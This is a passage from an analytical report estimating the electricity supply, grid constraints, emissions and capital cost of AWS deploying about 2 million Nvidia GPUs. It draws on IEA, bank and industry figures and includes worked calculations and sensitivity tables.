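Companies usually ask for a larger grid connection than they need on average, to allow for growth and equipment failures. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use about 50 percent of their connection capacity. The IEA cites 75 percent for a group of hyperscale sites studied by EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. The GPUs' average load is about 4.9 GW, so AWS might request 6.5 to 9.8 GW of connections for them. Adding up connection requests can therefore overstate how much power the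 GPUs will use.

Amazon and Talen Energy, which owns most of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, have used two of these arrangements. Talen first supplied an Amazon data center beside the plant from behind the meter. After federal regulators blocked an expansion of that arrangement in 2024, the companies switched to what E&E News' *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal* calls "a more standard power purchase agreement." Under the new contract, the plant sends its power to the grid and Talen acts as AWS's retail electricity supplier, according to Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA*.

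The change lets Amazon use the power at other sites in Pennsylvania. The grid can also supply the data centers when a reactor shuts down for refueling. But the change makes Amazon depend on the same transmission lines as everyone else.

### Matching a year's energy and supplying every hour

A company can buy as much electricity in a year as it uses and still depend on other power plants much of the time. To buy 43 TWh a year from solar farms that produce, on average, 25 percent of their maximum output, AWS would need about 20 GW of solar panels. On a sunny afternoon, the panels could produce three or four times what the GPUs were using. At midnight they would produce nothing, but the GPUs would still need about 5 GW, and on many grids most of that would come from gas or coal.

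The IEA describes this as the difference between the "financial" electricity mix and the physical one. Some companies are trying to close the gap by matching their use hour by hour, which Google and Microsoft aim to do by 2030. The IEA finds that wind, solar and batteries can match up to 80 percent of hours at about the same cost as yearly matching. Getting close to 100 percent costs more, mostly because of the extra storage.

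In 2025, data center operators worldwide signed renewable power purchase agreements for a little over 40 TWh a year, according to the IEA. Matching the annual electricity use of AWS's additional GPUs with renewable purchases would take about the same amount.

Grid operators also need enough power plants for the hours of highest demand, and in some regions they pay separately for **capacity**, a promise to be available when the grid needs power. A plant owner can sell capacity apart from the electricity it generates. In November, Talen sold 750 MW of capacity from an Ohio gas plant for seven years, starting with the 2029–30 delivery year. The buyer will pay about $100 million a year, and Talen keeps what it earns from selling the plant's electricity (Talen Energy's *Talen Signs 750 MW Long-Term Capacity Agreement* (2026)).

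AWS therefore needs enough energy over the year, enough power plant capacity at peak times, and a grid connection that can carry the power to each site. A solar contract mostly helps with the annual energy need.

### What Amazon has lined up

Amazon has announced several large sources of electricity, but none is reserved for the 2 million GPUs. These sources also have to power Trainium chips and ordinary cloud services.

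| Source | Size | Status and timing | Available by the end of 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talen, Susquehanna nuclear plant, Pennsylvania | 1,920 MW | Plant running; full deliveries by 2032 | Partly |
| Vistra, Comanche Peak nuclear plant, Texas | 1,200 MW | Plant running; first power in 2027, full use by 2032 | Partly |
| X-energy small reactors, Washington State | 320 MW at first, up to 960 MW | Planned for the 2030s | No |
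| Utility gas plants and batteries, northern Indiana | 2,600 MW of gas, 400 MW of batteries | Contract announced in 2025; construction into the early 2030s | Probably only a small part |
| Wind and solar contracts | About 34 GW worldwide in early 2025 | Many projects running | Yes, but not at every hour |

Amazon's contract with Talen runs through 2042, according to the American Public Power Association, and is worth $18 billion over 17 years. If Talen delivered the full 1,920 MW from the first day, the price would be about $63 per megawatt-hour (MWh). The real price must be higher, because deliveries build up gradually. They should reach the full amount by 2032, possibly sooner, according to World Nuclear News' *New supply agreement expands Talen-Amazon partnership*. AllMind AI, which publishes automated summaries of company news, gives an unconfirmed interim target of 1,200 MW by 2029.

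The power company Vistra told investors in February 2026 that Amazon would build a site to use 1,200 MW, and that deliveries would start in 2027 (World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants*). If deliveries rise steadily to the full amount in 2032, they would reach about 400 MW by the end of 2028. Adding Talen's interim target suggests about 1.5 GW of nuclear power by then, or about a fifth of what the GPUs need. At full size, the Vistra and Talen contracts would supply about 25 TWh a year in total.

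Both plants were already running when Amazon signed, so these contracts add no new electricity at first. They give Amazon a secure supply, but other customers who relied on the same plants need another source. The contracts include options for new reactors and for upgrades to raise the existing plants' output.

In October 2024, Amazon invested in X-energy, a company developing small nuclear reactors, and set a goal of more than 5 GW of new projects by 2039. The first should be four 80 MW reactors in Washington State. The IEA expects the world's first commercial small modular reactors to start around 2030, so this project can't power the GPUs in 2027 and 2028. By 2039, AWS would have replaced most of those GPUs.

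**Gas in Indiana.** The utility NiSource plans to build two 1,300 MW gas plants and 400 MW of batteries to serve Amazon's data centers in northern Indiana, where Amazon has said it will add 2.4 GW of data centers. S&P Global (2026) forecasts that all data centers in Indiana will need less than that from the grid in 2026: 1.6 GW, more than double the year before. Of Amazon's announced projects, this one comes closest to providing new, round-the-clock power on the scale the GPUs need, but most of it will probably come too late for them.

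Amazon says it matches all its electricity use with renewable energy over the year. Its existing data centers therefore take up most of its renewable energy contracts, and the GPUs would need new contracts. Solar farms and batteries are faster to build than gas or nuclear plants, so they are the most likely new supply to arrive by 2028. A four-hour battery can store solar power for the evening but not enough to cover a cloudy week.

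Most of the 7 GW will therefore have to come from ordinary utility service, supplied by plants that already exist or are under construction. Most data centers get their power this way, and AWS doesn't have to announce such contracts, so the public list of deals probably understates its supply, but there is no way to tell by how much.

### What slows new supply

A data center takes one or two years to build, and almost all power infrastructure takes longer. The table uses IEA lead times to show when equipment ordered in December 2026 would be ready.

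| Item | Typical wait | If ordered now |
|---|---|---|
| Data center | 1 to 2 years | End of 2027 to end of 2028 |
| Large transformer | 2 to 3 years | End of 2028 to end of 2029 |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years | End of 2031 |
| New grid connection in a crowded area | Up to 5 to 10 years | 2031 to 2036 |

AWS needs to have already ordered most of the equipment it needs for 2028, or to have a place in the queue. Amazon spends on buildings about two years before servers, which suggests that it has done so, although the company doesn't publish its equipment orders.

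**Connection queues** form because a utility has to check whether its lines and substations can carry each new load, and then build whatever is missing. Speculative requests make the queues longer, because a developer may apply in several places for a data center it will build only once, and utilities have to study every application.

**Gas turbines** are scarce because only a few companies make large ones. Together these companies can produce about 50 to 60 GW a year, and orders jumped by 70 percent in 2025. Data centers account for only part of the demand. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60 percent of the orders, and the IEA could link only about a tenth of US orders directly to data centers. Some companies are also ordering early for fear of missing out, which lengthens the wait for everyone.

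Nuclear contracts signed now also start too late. The power company Constellation's new long-term contracts all start between 2029 and 2032, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*.

A lack of **local consent** can stop a project even where power is available. In February 2026, all three commissioners of Montour County, Pennsylvania, voted against rezoning farmland for a data center near one of Talen's gas plants. Good (2026) reports that the commissioners were concerned about affordability and the environment, and that Talen still planned to sign a 1 GW data center contract for delivery in 2028. Money helps a developer find another site, but the developer may have to restart the permitting and grid connection processes there.

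Some regions have too few power plants as well as too few power lines. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Pennsylvania, Virginia and Ohio, was working to close a capacity shortfall in November, according to EconoTimes' *Talen Adds 750 MW Capacity Deal as PJM Addresses Regional Supply Gap* (2026). Amazon has many of its data centers in this region. A new data center there adds to demand that PJM is already struggling to meet, even if the building is finished and connected to the grid.

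### Building a plant on site

Some developers are avoiding the queue by generating their own electricity. A third of planned US data centers would use behind-the-meter power, mostly from gas, according to Cleanview research cited in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030*.

Developers will probably build far fewer on-site power plants than they have planned. The IEA tracked 63 planned plants, totaling 50 GW, by satellite. In February 2026, three-quarters of that capacity showed no sign of construction and about 5 percent was complete, the same share as a year earlier. The IEA expects on-site plants to cover only 6 to 13 percent of the growth in US data center capacity by 2030.

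On-site power is expensive because it needs spare turbines to be reliable. A gas turbine is available only 85 to 95 percent of the time, whereas data centers aim for at least 99.999 percent. A 1 GW data center without a grid connection therefore needs about 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Supplying all 7 GW this way would take 9 to 12 GW of turbines, or roughly a fifth of a year's world production. Even with spares, a pipeline failure could stop all the turbines at a site at once if they share the same gas pipeline.

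The IEA estimates that electricity from such a plant costs about $180 to $220 per MWh when turbines are available 85 percent of the time. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per MWh for grid power. For 43 TWh, the difference would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

A developer might still pay the higher price of on-site gas to avoid a long delay. The hypothetical $4 million rack described earlier costs $800,000 a year to own and about $67,000 a year in electricity. Tripling the electricity price would add $134,000 a year, much less than the cost of leaving the rack idle. On-site gas therefore makes most sense for the few years before the grid connection is ready. The IEA's largest example, a data center in Tennessee, started with more than 400 MW of gas turbines and scaled them back after it got a 150 MW grid connection.

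Turbines also have difficulty following the power demand of AI computing, because thousands of GPUs can start or stop work at the same time. The IEA describes one block of an AI data center whose demand went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A gas turbine of the type often used on site needs about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill. Batteries have to make up the difference between supply and demand. Sites on the grid also need batteries, so that sudden swings don't disturb other customers.

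### Using less when the grid is short

AWS could also get connected sooner by agreeing to draw less power when demand on the grid is highest, which the industry calls a flexible or non-firm connection. Grids have to be large enough for their busiest hours, often on very hot or cold days, so they have spare capacity for most of the year. A utility may be able to connect a new data center years earlier if it doesn't have to supply the full load in those few hours.

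AWS could reduce peak demand on the grid while losing very little computing. If it cut 1.75 GW, a quarter of the GPUs' maximum power draw, for 100 hours a year, it would give up 0.175 TWh, or 0.4 percent of the GPUs' annual electricity use. The grid would then need 1.75 GW less capacity at its peak, about the output of two large gas plants.

AWS could make such a cut by pausing training runs, moving users' requests to another region, slowing the GPUs down or switching to batteries. Covering 1.75 GW for four hours would take 7 gigawatt-hours of batteries. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of battery storage by 2030, so this is feasible for the industry.

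Contracts are probably the main obstacle. AWS rents many of its GPUs to customers, who decide what to run and expect the machines to be available. AWS can't pause their work unless the contract allows it, and AWS has already sold most of its capacity for 2027. The government's GPUs would be especially hard to interrupt. Batteries avoid these problems but cost more than pausing a training run.

Some regulators are starting to require flexibility. A 2025 Texas law requires new loads of 75 MW or more that connect from 2026 onward to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut their power in an emergency.

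### Do other customers pay?

A new data center can raise or lower other people's electricity bills. For example, a utility that spends $1 billion a year on its grid and power plants and sells 10 TWh has to charge an average of $100 per MWh to cover its costs. If a data center adds 2 TWh of annual sales and the utility has enough spare capacity, the cost per MWh falls to $83. If the utility has to spend another $300 million a year on new equipment, the cost rises to $108, and other customers pay more unless the data center covers the difference.

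The IEA also concludes that growth tends to raise prices where supply is tight and can lower them where there is a surplus. It adds that data centers carry a special risk because utilities have to invest years ahead for loads that may turn out smaller than promised.

Several studies have found costs moving to other customers in the PJM region:

- The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined transmission projects from 2024 in seven states. It found that utilities were passing on about $4.3 billion in costs for connecting data centers to their customers as a whole.
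- PJM's independent market monitor calculated that current and expected data center demand added $9.3 billion to the region's capacity costs for 2025–26. PJM buys capacity through an auction, and when supply is short, the higher price applies to every customer's share.

Amazon says its data centers pay utilities enough to cover the cost of serving them. The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics, which Amazon commissioned to study several of the utilities that serve it, found that a typical 100 MW data center would pay its utility about $3.4 million more in 2025 than it cost to serve. Amazon also says that its Indiana agreement will save the utility's other customers about $1 billion over 15 years.

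Both sides could be right, because they measure different costs. A data center can pay its utility more than enough to cover the lines and power plants that serve it, while its demand raises an auction price that millions of people in other states also pay. Amazon's study is useful evidence for the first point, although Amazon paid for it and it covers only some of the company's locations. The market monitor's figure is stronger evidence for the second, but it includes forecast demand from data centers that may never open.

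New rules deal mainly with the costs of individual utilities. From January 2027, large new customers of Dominion Energy in Virginia will have to sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85 percent of the grid capacity and 60 percent of the generating capacity they request, even if they use less. In March 2026, Amazon and other large technology companies signed a White House pledge to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades that their data centers need.

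Minimum payments protect households if a data center closes early or never fills up, and they discourage speculative requests. They do less to lower capacity prices, which will stay high until the region has more power plants or less demand at peak times. A flexible connection or a new plant paid for by Amazon would help lower those prices, but a contract for the output of an existing nuclear plant would not.

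### Emissions

The GPUs' emissions depend mostly on how much of their electricity comes from gas. Burning gas releases about 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh of heat. A simple turbine turns about 40 percent of that heat into electricity, so it emits 0.5 tonnes per MWh of electricity. A modern combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's hot exhaust to make steam, emits about 0.35 tonnes.

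| Supply for 43 TWh a year | Combined-cycle gas | Simple gas turbines |
|---|---|---|
| Gas-heavy: 80% gas, 20% low-carbon | 12 million tonnes | 17 million tonnes |
| Low-carbon: 20% gas, 80% low-carbon | 3 million tonnes | 4 million tonnes |

These figures exclude methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines, and the emissions from making the chips and buildings. Using coal power would raise them, since a coal plant emits two to three times as much per MWh as a combined-cycle gas plant.

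The world average emissions rate for data centers falls within the gas-heavy range. The IEA expects data center emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035, which implies roughly 175 million tonnes today, or 0.36 tonnes per MWh. At that rate, using 43 TWh a year would emit about 15 million tonnes annually. The IEA expects data centers to produce only about 2 percent of the electricity sector's emissions even in 2035.

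Amazon could report much lower emissions than any of these figures. If it buys enough renewable energy over the year, its accounts can show almost no emissions from electricity, even when gas plants supply the GPUs at night. Its nuclear contracts can also make its reported emissions look low. If Amazon buys electricity from the Susquehanna nuclear plant and a gas plant replaces it for other customers, total emissions rise by about as much as if Amazon had used the gas power itself.

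The climate impact therefore depends mostly on the new supply, and in the United States much of that is likely to be gas. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) finds that gas dominates the additional supply for data centers under its reference policies, and that companies' carbon-free commitments could change the mix. For AWS's GPUs, the gas-heavy case is more likely in 2028. The low-carbon case would require Amazon to pay for about 34 TWh a year of new low-carbon electricity, with enough storage to deliver most of it when the GPUs need it.

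## Estimating the capital cost

If most of the 2 million GPUs are Rubin, buying them and building the data centers to run them would cost about $340 billion. About $255 billion of that would pay for computing equipment and $85 billion for buildings and their power equipment. Other reasonable price assumptions give totals from $250 billion to $460 billion.

AWS and Nvidia have not published a price, so the estimate relies on what banks, manufacturers and Nvidia itself have said about 2026 costs. The formula is:

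**capital cost = GPUs × (rack price per GPU + network and storage per GPU) + site power × cost of buildings and power equipment per megawatt**

The rack price per GPU is the price of a full rack divided by its 72 GPUs. The network and storage part covers the computing equipment in other racks. The last part covers the building, cooling, transformers and backup power, but not power plants.

### Rack prices

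The most detailed estimate comes from the bank Morgan Stanley, which puts a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack at about $7.8 million and a Blackwell Ultra rack at about $4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The Rubin price breaks down as follows:

- **GPUs:** 72 at $55,000 each, or $3.96 million
- **CPUs:** 36 at $5,000 each, or $0.18 million
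- **Memory and storage drives:** about $2 million
- **Everything else,** including switches, circuit boards, cooling and power supplies: about $1.7 million

PC Gamer points out that the figures are what cloud companies pay, so they already include Nvidia's profit. Some coverage calls them a bill of materials, although that term usually means the manufacturer's own cost.

Other estimates for the same rack range from $7 million to $9.1 million. *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* (Zafar) reports the highest bank estimate, $9.1 million. *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* (Mujtaba) reports the same figure from Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu. *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* (3DTested) cites an estimate of up to $8.8 million from DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade newspaper.

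Bernstein estimated in late 2025 that the computing hardware in an original Blackwell rack cost $3.4 million, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The only price for Rubin Ultra is an estimate of about $21 million per rack, from Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra rack costs could reach $21 million*.

| Rack | Price | Who estimated it | Their position |
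|---|---|---|---|
| Original Blackwell | $3.4 million | Bernstein | Broker that sells research to investors |
| Blackwell Ultra | $4 million | Morgan Stanley | Bank that sells research to investors |
| Vera Rubin | $7 million | Tom's Hardware's unnamed source, March 2026 | Unknown |
| Vera Rubin | $7.8 million | Morgan Stanley | As above |
| Vera Rubin | Up to $8.8 million | DigiTimes | Newspaper with contacts among suppliers |
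| Vera Rubin | $9.1 million | Bernstein | As above; assumes 2027 memory prices |
| Vera Rubin | $9.1 million | Foxconn's chairman | Assembles the racks and wants more AI data centers built |
| Rubin Ultra | $21 million | Unnamed | Unknown |

Foxconn knows what racks sell for, but Liu may have been quoting Bernstein's number, so the two $9.1 million figures may not be independent. A working value of $8.5 million for Rubin is about halfway between the Morgan Stanley and Bernstein estimates.

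The Rubin Ultra figure is probably for a Kyber rack with 144 packages, which would make it $10.5 million per 72 packages. It may also be based on the four-die package that Nvidia has reportedly dropped. But halving it again to adjust for that would make Rubin Ultra much cheaper than Rubin, which is implausible for a newer product with at least as much silicon. The working value is therefore $10.5 million, about a quarter more than Rubin's, and the low and high values are higher than Rubin's by roughly the same proportion.

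| Price per 72 GPUs | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Rubin Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $3.5 million | $7 million | $8.5 million |
| Working value | $4 million | $8.5 million | $10.5 million |
| High | $5 million | $10 million | $12.5 million |
| Working value per GPU | $56,000 | $118,000 | $146,000 |

The high value for Rubin is 10 percent above Bernstein's estimate, to allow for further price increases.

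### Network, storage and installation

A rack's price covers only the rack as it leaves the factory. Wing VC estimates that a Blackwell rack costs about $5.7 million once it is running in a suitable building, excluding the building itself, storage and the main switches that connect large groups of racks.

There is no good public figure for what AWS spends on these items. This estimate adds 15 percent to the rack price, with a range of 10 to 25 percent. AWS may spend less than most buyers on networking because it designs some of its own equipment, including its Nitro network cards.

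Wing VC's $5.7 million is easy to confuse with Bernstein's total of $5.9 million for an original Blackwell rack. Bernstein's figure includes $2.5 million of physical infrastructure, such as the building and its power supply, while Wing VC's assumes the building already exists. Adding construction costs to Bernstein's total would count them twice.

### Buildings and power equipment

Bernstein's estimates imply a construction cost of about $15 million per megawatt (MW). A total of $35 billion per gigawatt, at $5.9 million per rack, works out to about 5,900 racks per gigawatt. At $2.5 million per rack, the physical infrastructure would cost about $15 billion per gigawatt.

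Liu's figures give a similar number. He said a 1 GW Vera Rubin data center would cost up to $47 billion and hold about 3,557 racks. The racks account for $32.4 billion, which leaves $14.6 billion, or $14.6 million per MW. But that remainder probably also includes network and storage equipment. If that equipment adds 15 percent to the cost of the racks, the building and its power equipment cost about $9.8 million per MW.

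The lowest figure is for a Microsoft site. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) reports that Microsoft spent $3.3 billion on a 450 MW Blackwell data center, or about $7.3 million per MW. That is too low to include the GPUs, though Lockwood treats it as the whole capital cost. At the working power values, 450 MW would run about 2,500 Blackwell Ultra racks, which would cost $8.6 billion even at Bernstein's lower price for the original Blackwell rack. The $3.3 billion therefore probably paid for only the building and its power equipment.

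A reasonable working estimate is $12 million per MW of site power, with a range of $8 million to $15 million. AWS would pay this cost through rent for any buildings it leases.

### A worked case

The mostly Rubin mix has 20 percent Blackwell Ultra, 60 percent Rubin and 20 percent Rubin Ultra:

1. **Average rack price:** 0.2 × $4 million + 0.6 × $8.5 million + 0.2 × $10.5 million = $8 million per 72 GPUs
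2. **Rack price per GPU:** $8 million ÷ 72 = $111,000
3. **All racks:** $111,000 × 2,000,000 = $222 billion
4. **Network and storage:** 15 percent of $222 billion = $33 billion
5. **All computing equipment:** $222 billion + $33 billion = $255 billion
6. **Buildings and power equipment:** 7,100 MW × $12 million = $85 billion
7. **Total:** $255 billion + $85 billion = $340 billion

That is $170,000 per GPU, about three times Morgan Stanley's price for the Rubin GPU itself. Multiplying the GPU price by 2 million gives only $110 billion, which leaves out two-thirds of the cost.

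### Results for each product mix

The next table uses the site power estimated above for each mix, and its low and high columns work as before.

| Case | Average price per 72 GPUs | Low | Working value | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Blackwell Ultra | $6.0 million | $195 billion | $265 billion | $360 billion |
| Mostly Rubin | $8.0 million | $250 billion | $340 billion | $460 billion |
| Large Rubin Ultra share | $9.1 million | $275 billion | $380 billion | $520 billion |
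| Mostly Rubin, if "GPU" means a die | $8.0 million | $125 billion | $170 billion | $230 billion |

Changing the product mix from mostly Blackwell Ultra to a large share of Rubin Ultra raises site power by 28 percent and total cost by about 45 percent. Cost rises more than power because newer racks cost more per kilowatt.

Changing one input at a time in the mostly Rubin case gives these results:

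| Input | Values tried | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "GPU" | Die or package | $170 or $340 billion |
| Product mix | Mostly Blackwell Ultra to large Rubin Ultra share | $265 to $380 billion |
| Rack prices | Low to high for all three generations | $295 to $390 billion |
| Construction cost | $8 million to $15 million per MW | $310 to $360 billion |
| Site power | 5.9 to 8.7 GW | $325 to $360 billion |
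| Network and storage | 10% to 25% of rack price | $330 to $365 billion |

Apart from the unlikely reading of "GPU" as a single die, rack prices and the product mix cause most of the uncertainty. A large error in construction cost would matter less, because buildings are only a quarter of the total.

### What Nvidia receives and what Amazon spends

News reports often treat Nvidia's sales, Amazon's equipment spending and the full cost of a project as the same number. For the 2 million GPUs they are far apart:

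| | Mostly Blackwell Ultra | Mostly Rubin | Large Rubin Ultra share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | $135 billion | $180 billion | $200 billion |
| Amazon's spending on computing equipment | $190 billion | $255 billion | $290 billion |
| Whole cost, with buildings and power equipment | $265 billion | $340 billion | $380 billion |

The first row assumes that Nvidia receives 80 percent of the rack price. In Morgan Stanley's breakdown, storage drives cost about $1 million per rack, and other companies may supply about $0.6 million more in cooling, boards and power supplies. That would leave Nvidia about $6.2 million of the $7.8 million rack price.

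The 80 percent is a judgment and could be much too high or much too low. If Nvidia were paid only for GPUs and CPUs, it would receive a little over half the rack price, or about $120 billion for the mostly Rubin mix.

Nvidia's own figures give a higher estimate. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held the day the AWS plan became public, Kress put Nvidia's revenue opportunity at $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin. She also said that 4.25 GW at the Ohio campus leased by OpenAI could support about 1.5 million Nvidia GPUs. Together, these figures imply Nvidia revenue of about $113,000 per GPU, or about $225 billion for 2 million.

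The $40 billion is an upper estimate for most buyers because it includes several kinds of networking equipment and Groq chips. Huang said on the same call that the vast majority of data centers would use just the Vera Rubin rack.

The Ohio figures are also good evidence that Nvidia was counting packages. They imply 2.8 kW per GPU, which is close to a Rubin package's share of rack power. If Nvidia had meant dies, each package would have 5.7 kW, far more than it needs. At that rate of 2.8 kW per GPU, 2 million GPUs would need 5.7 GW, slightly less than the low estimate of 5.9 GW for the mostly Rubin mix.

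### Checking against published costs per gigawatt

The mostly Rubin estimate comes to $48 billion per gigawatt of site power. Published figures run from $35 billion to $60 billion for a complete data center:

| Source | Generation | Cost per GW | Cost per GPU | Cost for 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, 2025 | Original Blackwell | $35 billion | $82,000 | $165 billion |
| Foxconn's chairman | Vera Rubin | Up to $47 billion | $184,000 | $365 billion |
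| Nvidia | Vera Rubin | $60 billion | $170,000 | $340 billion |
| **The formula, all Rubin** | **Rubin** | **$49 billion** | **$180,000** | **$360 billion** |
| **The formula, mostly Rubin** | **All three** | **$48 billion** | **$170,000** | **$340 billion** |

Nvidia's cost per gigawatt is higher than Foxconn's, but its cost per GPU is lower because Nvidia's Ohio figures imply about 353,000 GPUs per gigawatt, while Liu's imply about 256,000. Multiplying Nvidia's $60 billion by the 7.1 GW estimate would give $426 billion, but that combines Nvidia's cost per gigawatt with a different assumption about power per GPU. It is safest to convert a published cost per gigawatt to a cost per GPU first, using numbers from the same source.

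Differences in GPU generation explain most of the gap between Bernstein's and Nvidia's estimates. In 2025, Nvidia was already estimating $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, and Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was basing this on future, more expensive GPUs. The August 2026 call supports that explanation, since Huang tied the $60 billion to Vera Rubin. Kress put Nvidia's share at $18 billion per gigawatt for Hopper and $25 billion for Blackwell.

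Nvidia also has a reason to give a high figure for revenue per gigawatt, which appeals to investors because it means Nvidia can keep growing even if electricity supply grows slowly. Amazon, as a buyer, has the opposite interest, but it doesn't publish what it pays.

It is just as important to check what a figure includes. Nvidia's $40 billion covers only the products it could sell, and the other $20 billion has to pay for the building, power equipment and other companies' products. Lockwood scales up the cost of the Microsoft site to between $7.7 billion and $10 billion per gigawatt, which is reasonable for a building but far too low for a working AI data center.

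Whether a gigawatt refers to **IT power or site power** makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI puts the annual cost of a US data center with 1 GW of IT power and original Blackwell racks at $8.5 billion, including about $0.6 billion for electricity. It doesn't give a single up-front price, but the rest of the annual cost implies roughly $35 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or about $31 billion per gigawatt of site power. That is close to Bernstein's estimate for the same generation.

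The construction estimate has the same ambiguity. If $12 million per MW refers to IT power, the AWS buildings would cost $74 billion instead of $85 billion.

### Rising memory prices

Memory makes up 26 percent of the cost of a Vera Rubin rack, up from 9 percent in the previous generation, according to *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* (Mujtaba). Each rack has about 20.7 TB of high-bandwidth memory beside the GPUs and 54 TB of slower memory for the CPUs. Each also contains about $1 million or more of storage drives, while the original Blackwell rack had almost none.

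Memory prices account for almost all of the difference between the two bank estimates. Morgan Stanley assumed about $17 per gigabyte for the high-bandwidth memory, while Bernstein expects $53 in 2027. That difference adds about $0.75 million per rack. Bernstein allows $3.2 million per rack for all memory and storage, compared with Morgan Stanley's $2 million, and its estimate for the whole rack is $1.3 million higher.

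In the mostly Rubin mix, AWS would buy about 16,700 Rubin racks:

- At Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million, the whole plan costs about $327 billion.
- At Bernstein's $9.1 million, it costs about $352 billion.

If every rack were a Rubin rack, each further $10 rise in the price of a gigabyte of memory would increase the plan's cost by about $6 billion for high-bandwidth memory and $15 billion for CPU memory.

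Fierce Network reports that rising memory prices have already added $20 billion to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, although that increase covers all of Amazon's equipment, not just Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's new prices

In August, Nvidia said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of its fiscal year 2028, which starts around the end of January 2027. In November, Shilov reported that Nvidia had revised its pricing strategy for that year because of rising costs. Nvidia hasn't published the new prices, but its profit forecasts give some idea of how large the increases will be.

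Gross margin is the share of the selling price left after the cost of making a product. Nvidia's was about 75 percent in the August results, so a product sold for $100 cost about $25 to make. Nvidia expects a margin of 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028. If the product's cost rose by 20 percent to $30, Nvidia would have to charge about $109 to earn a margin of 72.5 percent. If the cost rose by 40 percent to $35, it would have to charge about $127.

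A 9 percent increase on everything Nvidia sells AWS under the plan would add about $16 billion. The working rack price already includes part of that increase, because Bernstein assumed Nvidia would pass higher memory costs on to customers. Adding the full increase to Bernstein's $9.1 million would count some of it twice.

Some of the GPUs may arrive before the new prices apply. On the August call, Kress said AWS was deploying the 2 million GPUs from that quarter through the second quarter of fiscal 2029, or roughly August 2026 to July 2028. Amazon gives the period as 2027 and 2028, perhaps because Nvidia was describing deliveries and Amazon when the GPUs go into use. If Nvidia delivers the same number each quarter, 500,000 would arrive before fiscal 2028 begins. Many of those would probably be Blackwell Ultra, the cheapest of the three generations.

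### Could AWS pay less?

AWS can negotiate for a lower price because it is one of Nvidia's largest customers and can use its own Trainium chips instead for some work. Nvidia could also afford a discount, because cutting prices by 10 percent would reduce a 75 percent margin only to about 72 percent.

Large cloud companies already push down assembly prices. Wccftech reports that they are unwilling to pay server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta the usual 10 percent margin, because 10 percent of such an expensive rack is a very large sum.

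But Nvidia has little reason to offer discounts while it can sell everything it makes. Its gross margin was still 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October, according to Nvidia, despite higher memory prices. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply (EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026)). In August, Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028, when its fiscal 2028 ends.

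Morgan Stanley's price is also for the largest cloud companies, so it may already reflect some of their bargaining power. The working estimate therefore assumes no further discount. If AWS got 10 percent off every rack, it would save about $22 billion. A discount is most likely on GPUs delivered in 2028, if supply has caught up with demand by then.

### From a total to a yearly cost

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company expects to use it. Amazon expects chips, servers and network equipment to last five to six years, and data centers 30 years or more.

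The $255 billion of equipment costs about $43 billion a year when spread over six years, or $51 billion a year over five. The buildings add about $3 billion a year over 30 years. The buildings figure is probably a little low, because cooling and power equipment usually wears out before the building does.

Electricity costs much less than the capital. The GPUs would use 43 TWh each year, which costs $3.6 billion at the average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI uses for US data centers.

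| Equipment life | Depreciation per year | Compared with electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $88 billion | 25 times |
| 5 years | $54 billion | 15 times |
| 6 years | $45 billion | 13 times |
| 7 years | $39 billion | 11 times |

Doubling the price of electricity would add $3.6 billion a year. Shortening the life of the equipment from six years to five and a half would add slightly more.

Liu gave a lower ratio, with depreciation six times the electricity bill. His depreciation figure of about $7.8 billion a year per gigawatt is similar to the estimate here. But he put electricity at $1.3 billion a year per gigawatt, or about 15 cents per kilowatt-hour even if the site runs at full power all year, which is much more than many large US customers pay.

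Running costs include more than electricity. Wing VC puts the cost of running a Blackwell rack at $240,000 to $410,000 a year. A 140 kW rack running constantly would use about $123,000 of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a large part of Wing VC's figure must cover other costs.

Depreciation also leaves out the return that investors expect on their money. Epoch AI accounts for both by multiplying the up-front cost by a fixed annual percentage, just as a mortgage payment covers both the loan and the interest. It uses 24 percent for computing equipment and 13 percent for buildings. For the AWS plan, that comes to $61 billion a year for computing equipment and $11 billion for buildings, and electricity brings the total to about $76 billion. To earn the return Epoch AI assumes, AWS would need that much revenue from the GPUs each year, plus enough to cover staff, maintenance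 and other costs.

### If the chips lose value sooner

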